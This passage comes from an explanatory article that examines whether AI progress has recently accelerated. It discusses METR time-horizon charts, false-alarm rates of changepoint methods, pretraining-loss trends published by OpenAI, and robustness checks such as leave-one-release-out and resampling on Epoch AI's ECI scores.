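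dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models. Two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and scores within two points of them, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of one pre-trained model. If so, even a chart with one point per model counts some training runs twice. With only Anthropic's larger models, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well.

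### False alarms and straight lines

Ho and colleagues used simulated models and benchmarks to test how soon their ability scale would reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. They hid the models' true abilities, estimated them from the simulated data, and fitted two connected lines to the estimates. With moderate noise, this method detected the doubling after two or three months.

The method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated pace never changed, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose one period in five contains a real doubling and the method detects every one. Out of 100 periods, it would report 20 real accelerations and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of its reports would be right.

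On the real data, the method estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of two that Ho and colleagues required for a detection. The estimated date is five months before the first reasoning models were released, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

The method gives each model one point, but repeated tests can still affect where that point falls. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the ability estimates.

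Scores on ADeLe, a collection of about 16,000 questions rated for difficulty on 18 scales, are weak evidence against an acceleration. Among 21 language models, the record scores rose along nearly straight lines on almost every group of scales. One scale measures the logarithm of the time a person would need, so a straight line there means exponential growth, as in METR's long trend. But a straight-line fit alone can't reveal a bend. The data also exclude Anthropic's models, and the best scores lie above the hardest questions in the collection, where estimates are least reliable.

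### A measure without human baselines

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, does not use human baselines. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should share this number, and published it for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's code.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

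Each model contributes one number, so this result can't come from a badly chosen group of people or from one model passing many tests. It still depends on one company and one body of code. The calculation also treats the change as a bend between two lasting slopes, so it raises the same question as the invented milestones.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the bend may be closer to a step. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Six months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.078, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate. Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would therefore not be enough, but gw's point is that OpenAI's difficulties had kept the old rate unusually low. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again.

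Measures based on test scores have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, a gain that a base model's loss doesn't include. So the sevenfold figure measures how much faster OpenAI's pre-training has improved, and traversal times need not have shortened by nearly as much.

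### Checking a claimed acceleration

Three checks would catch the false trend in the invented list, and a compiler can try them on real data too.

Leaving out one release at a time requires removing all of that release's crossings together. In the invented list, removing the 2024 release reduces the slope to zero.

In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models on the ECI, the slope for the 13 reasoning models stays between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year whichever one is removed. Removing GPT-4 from the ten older-style models raises their slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, which reduces the ratio between the two slopes from 2.2 to 1.3.

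GPT-4 is not a mistake in the data. After its release in March 2023, no model beat it on the index for almost a year, and a fair history should include that pause. But the claim that progress doubled depends heavily on the pause and on GPT-4's exact score, which is uncertain. If the score were at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval, the older slope would be 8.8 points a year and the ratio would be 1.6. (Epoch AI's April study also had a score for GPT-3.5 from 2022, which gives it a longer view of the earlier pace.)

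To check the trend, the compiler resamples releases rather than individual crossings, drawing them at random, with repeats, until the new list has as many as the old one. For the invented list of five systems, about a third of the resampled lists leave out the 2024 release and show no trend. Resampling individual crossings would almost never leave out all twenty from that release, so the trend would look secure. Kwa and colleagues resampled models in a separate analysis of when AI would reach a one-month time horizon. The check is rough when there are very few releases, and it can't account for causes that affected every release of the period.

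The compiler fits two trends to the ECI scores of the 23 record-setting AI models and compares their typical errors. One trend has a constant slope and a jump, and the other has two different slopes.

| Models included | One slope and a jump | Two slopes and a jump |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Without GPT-4 | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |

With GPT-4 included, a change of slope clearly fits the data best. Without it, a constant pace of about 13 points a year and a single jump of about 6 points fit nearly as well, and the remaining difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each model's score. Running these 23 models on more benchmarks would make their scores more precise, but researchers would need to test more models from 2021 and 2022 to learn how fast AI was improving before GPT-4.
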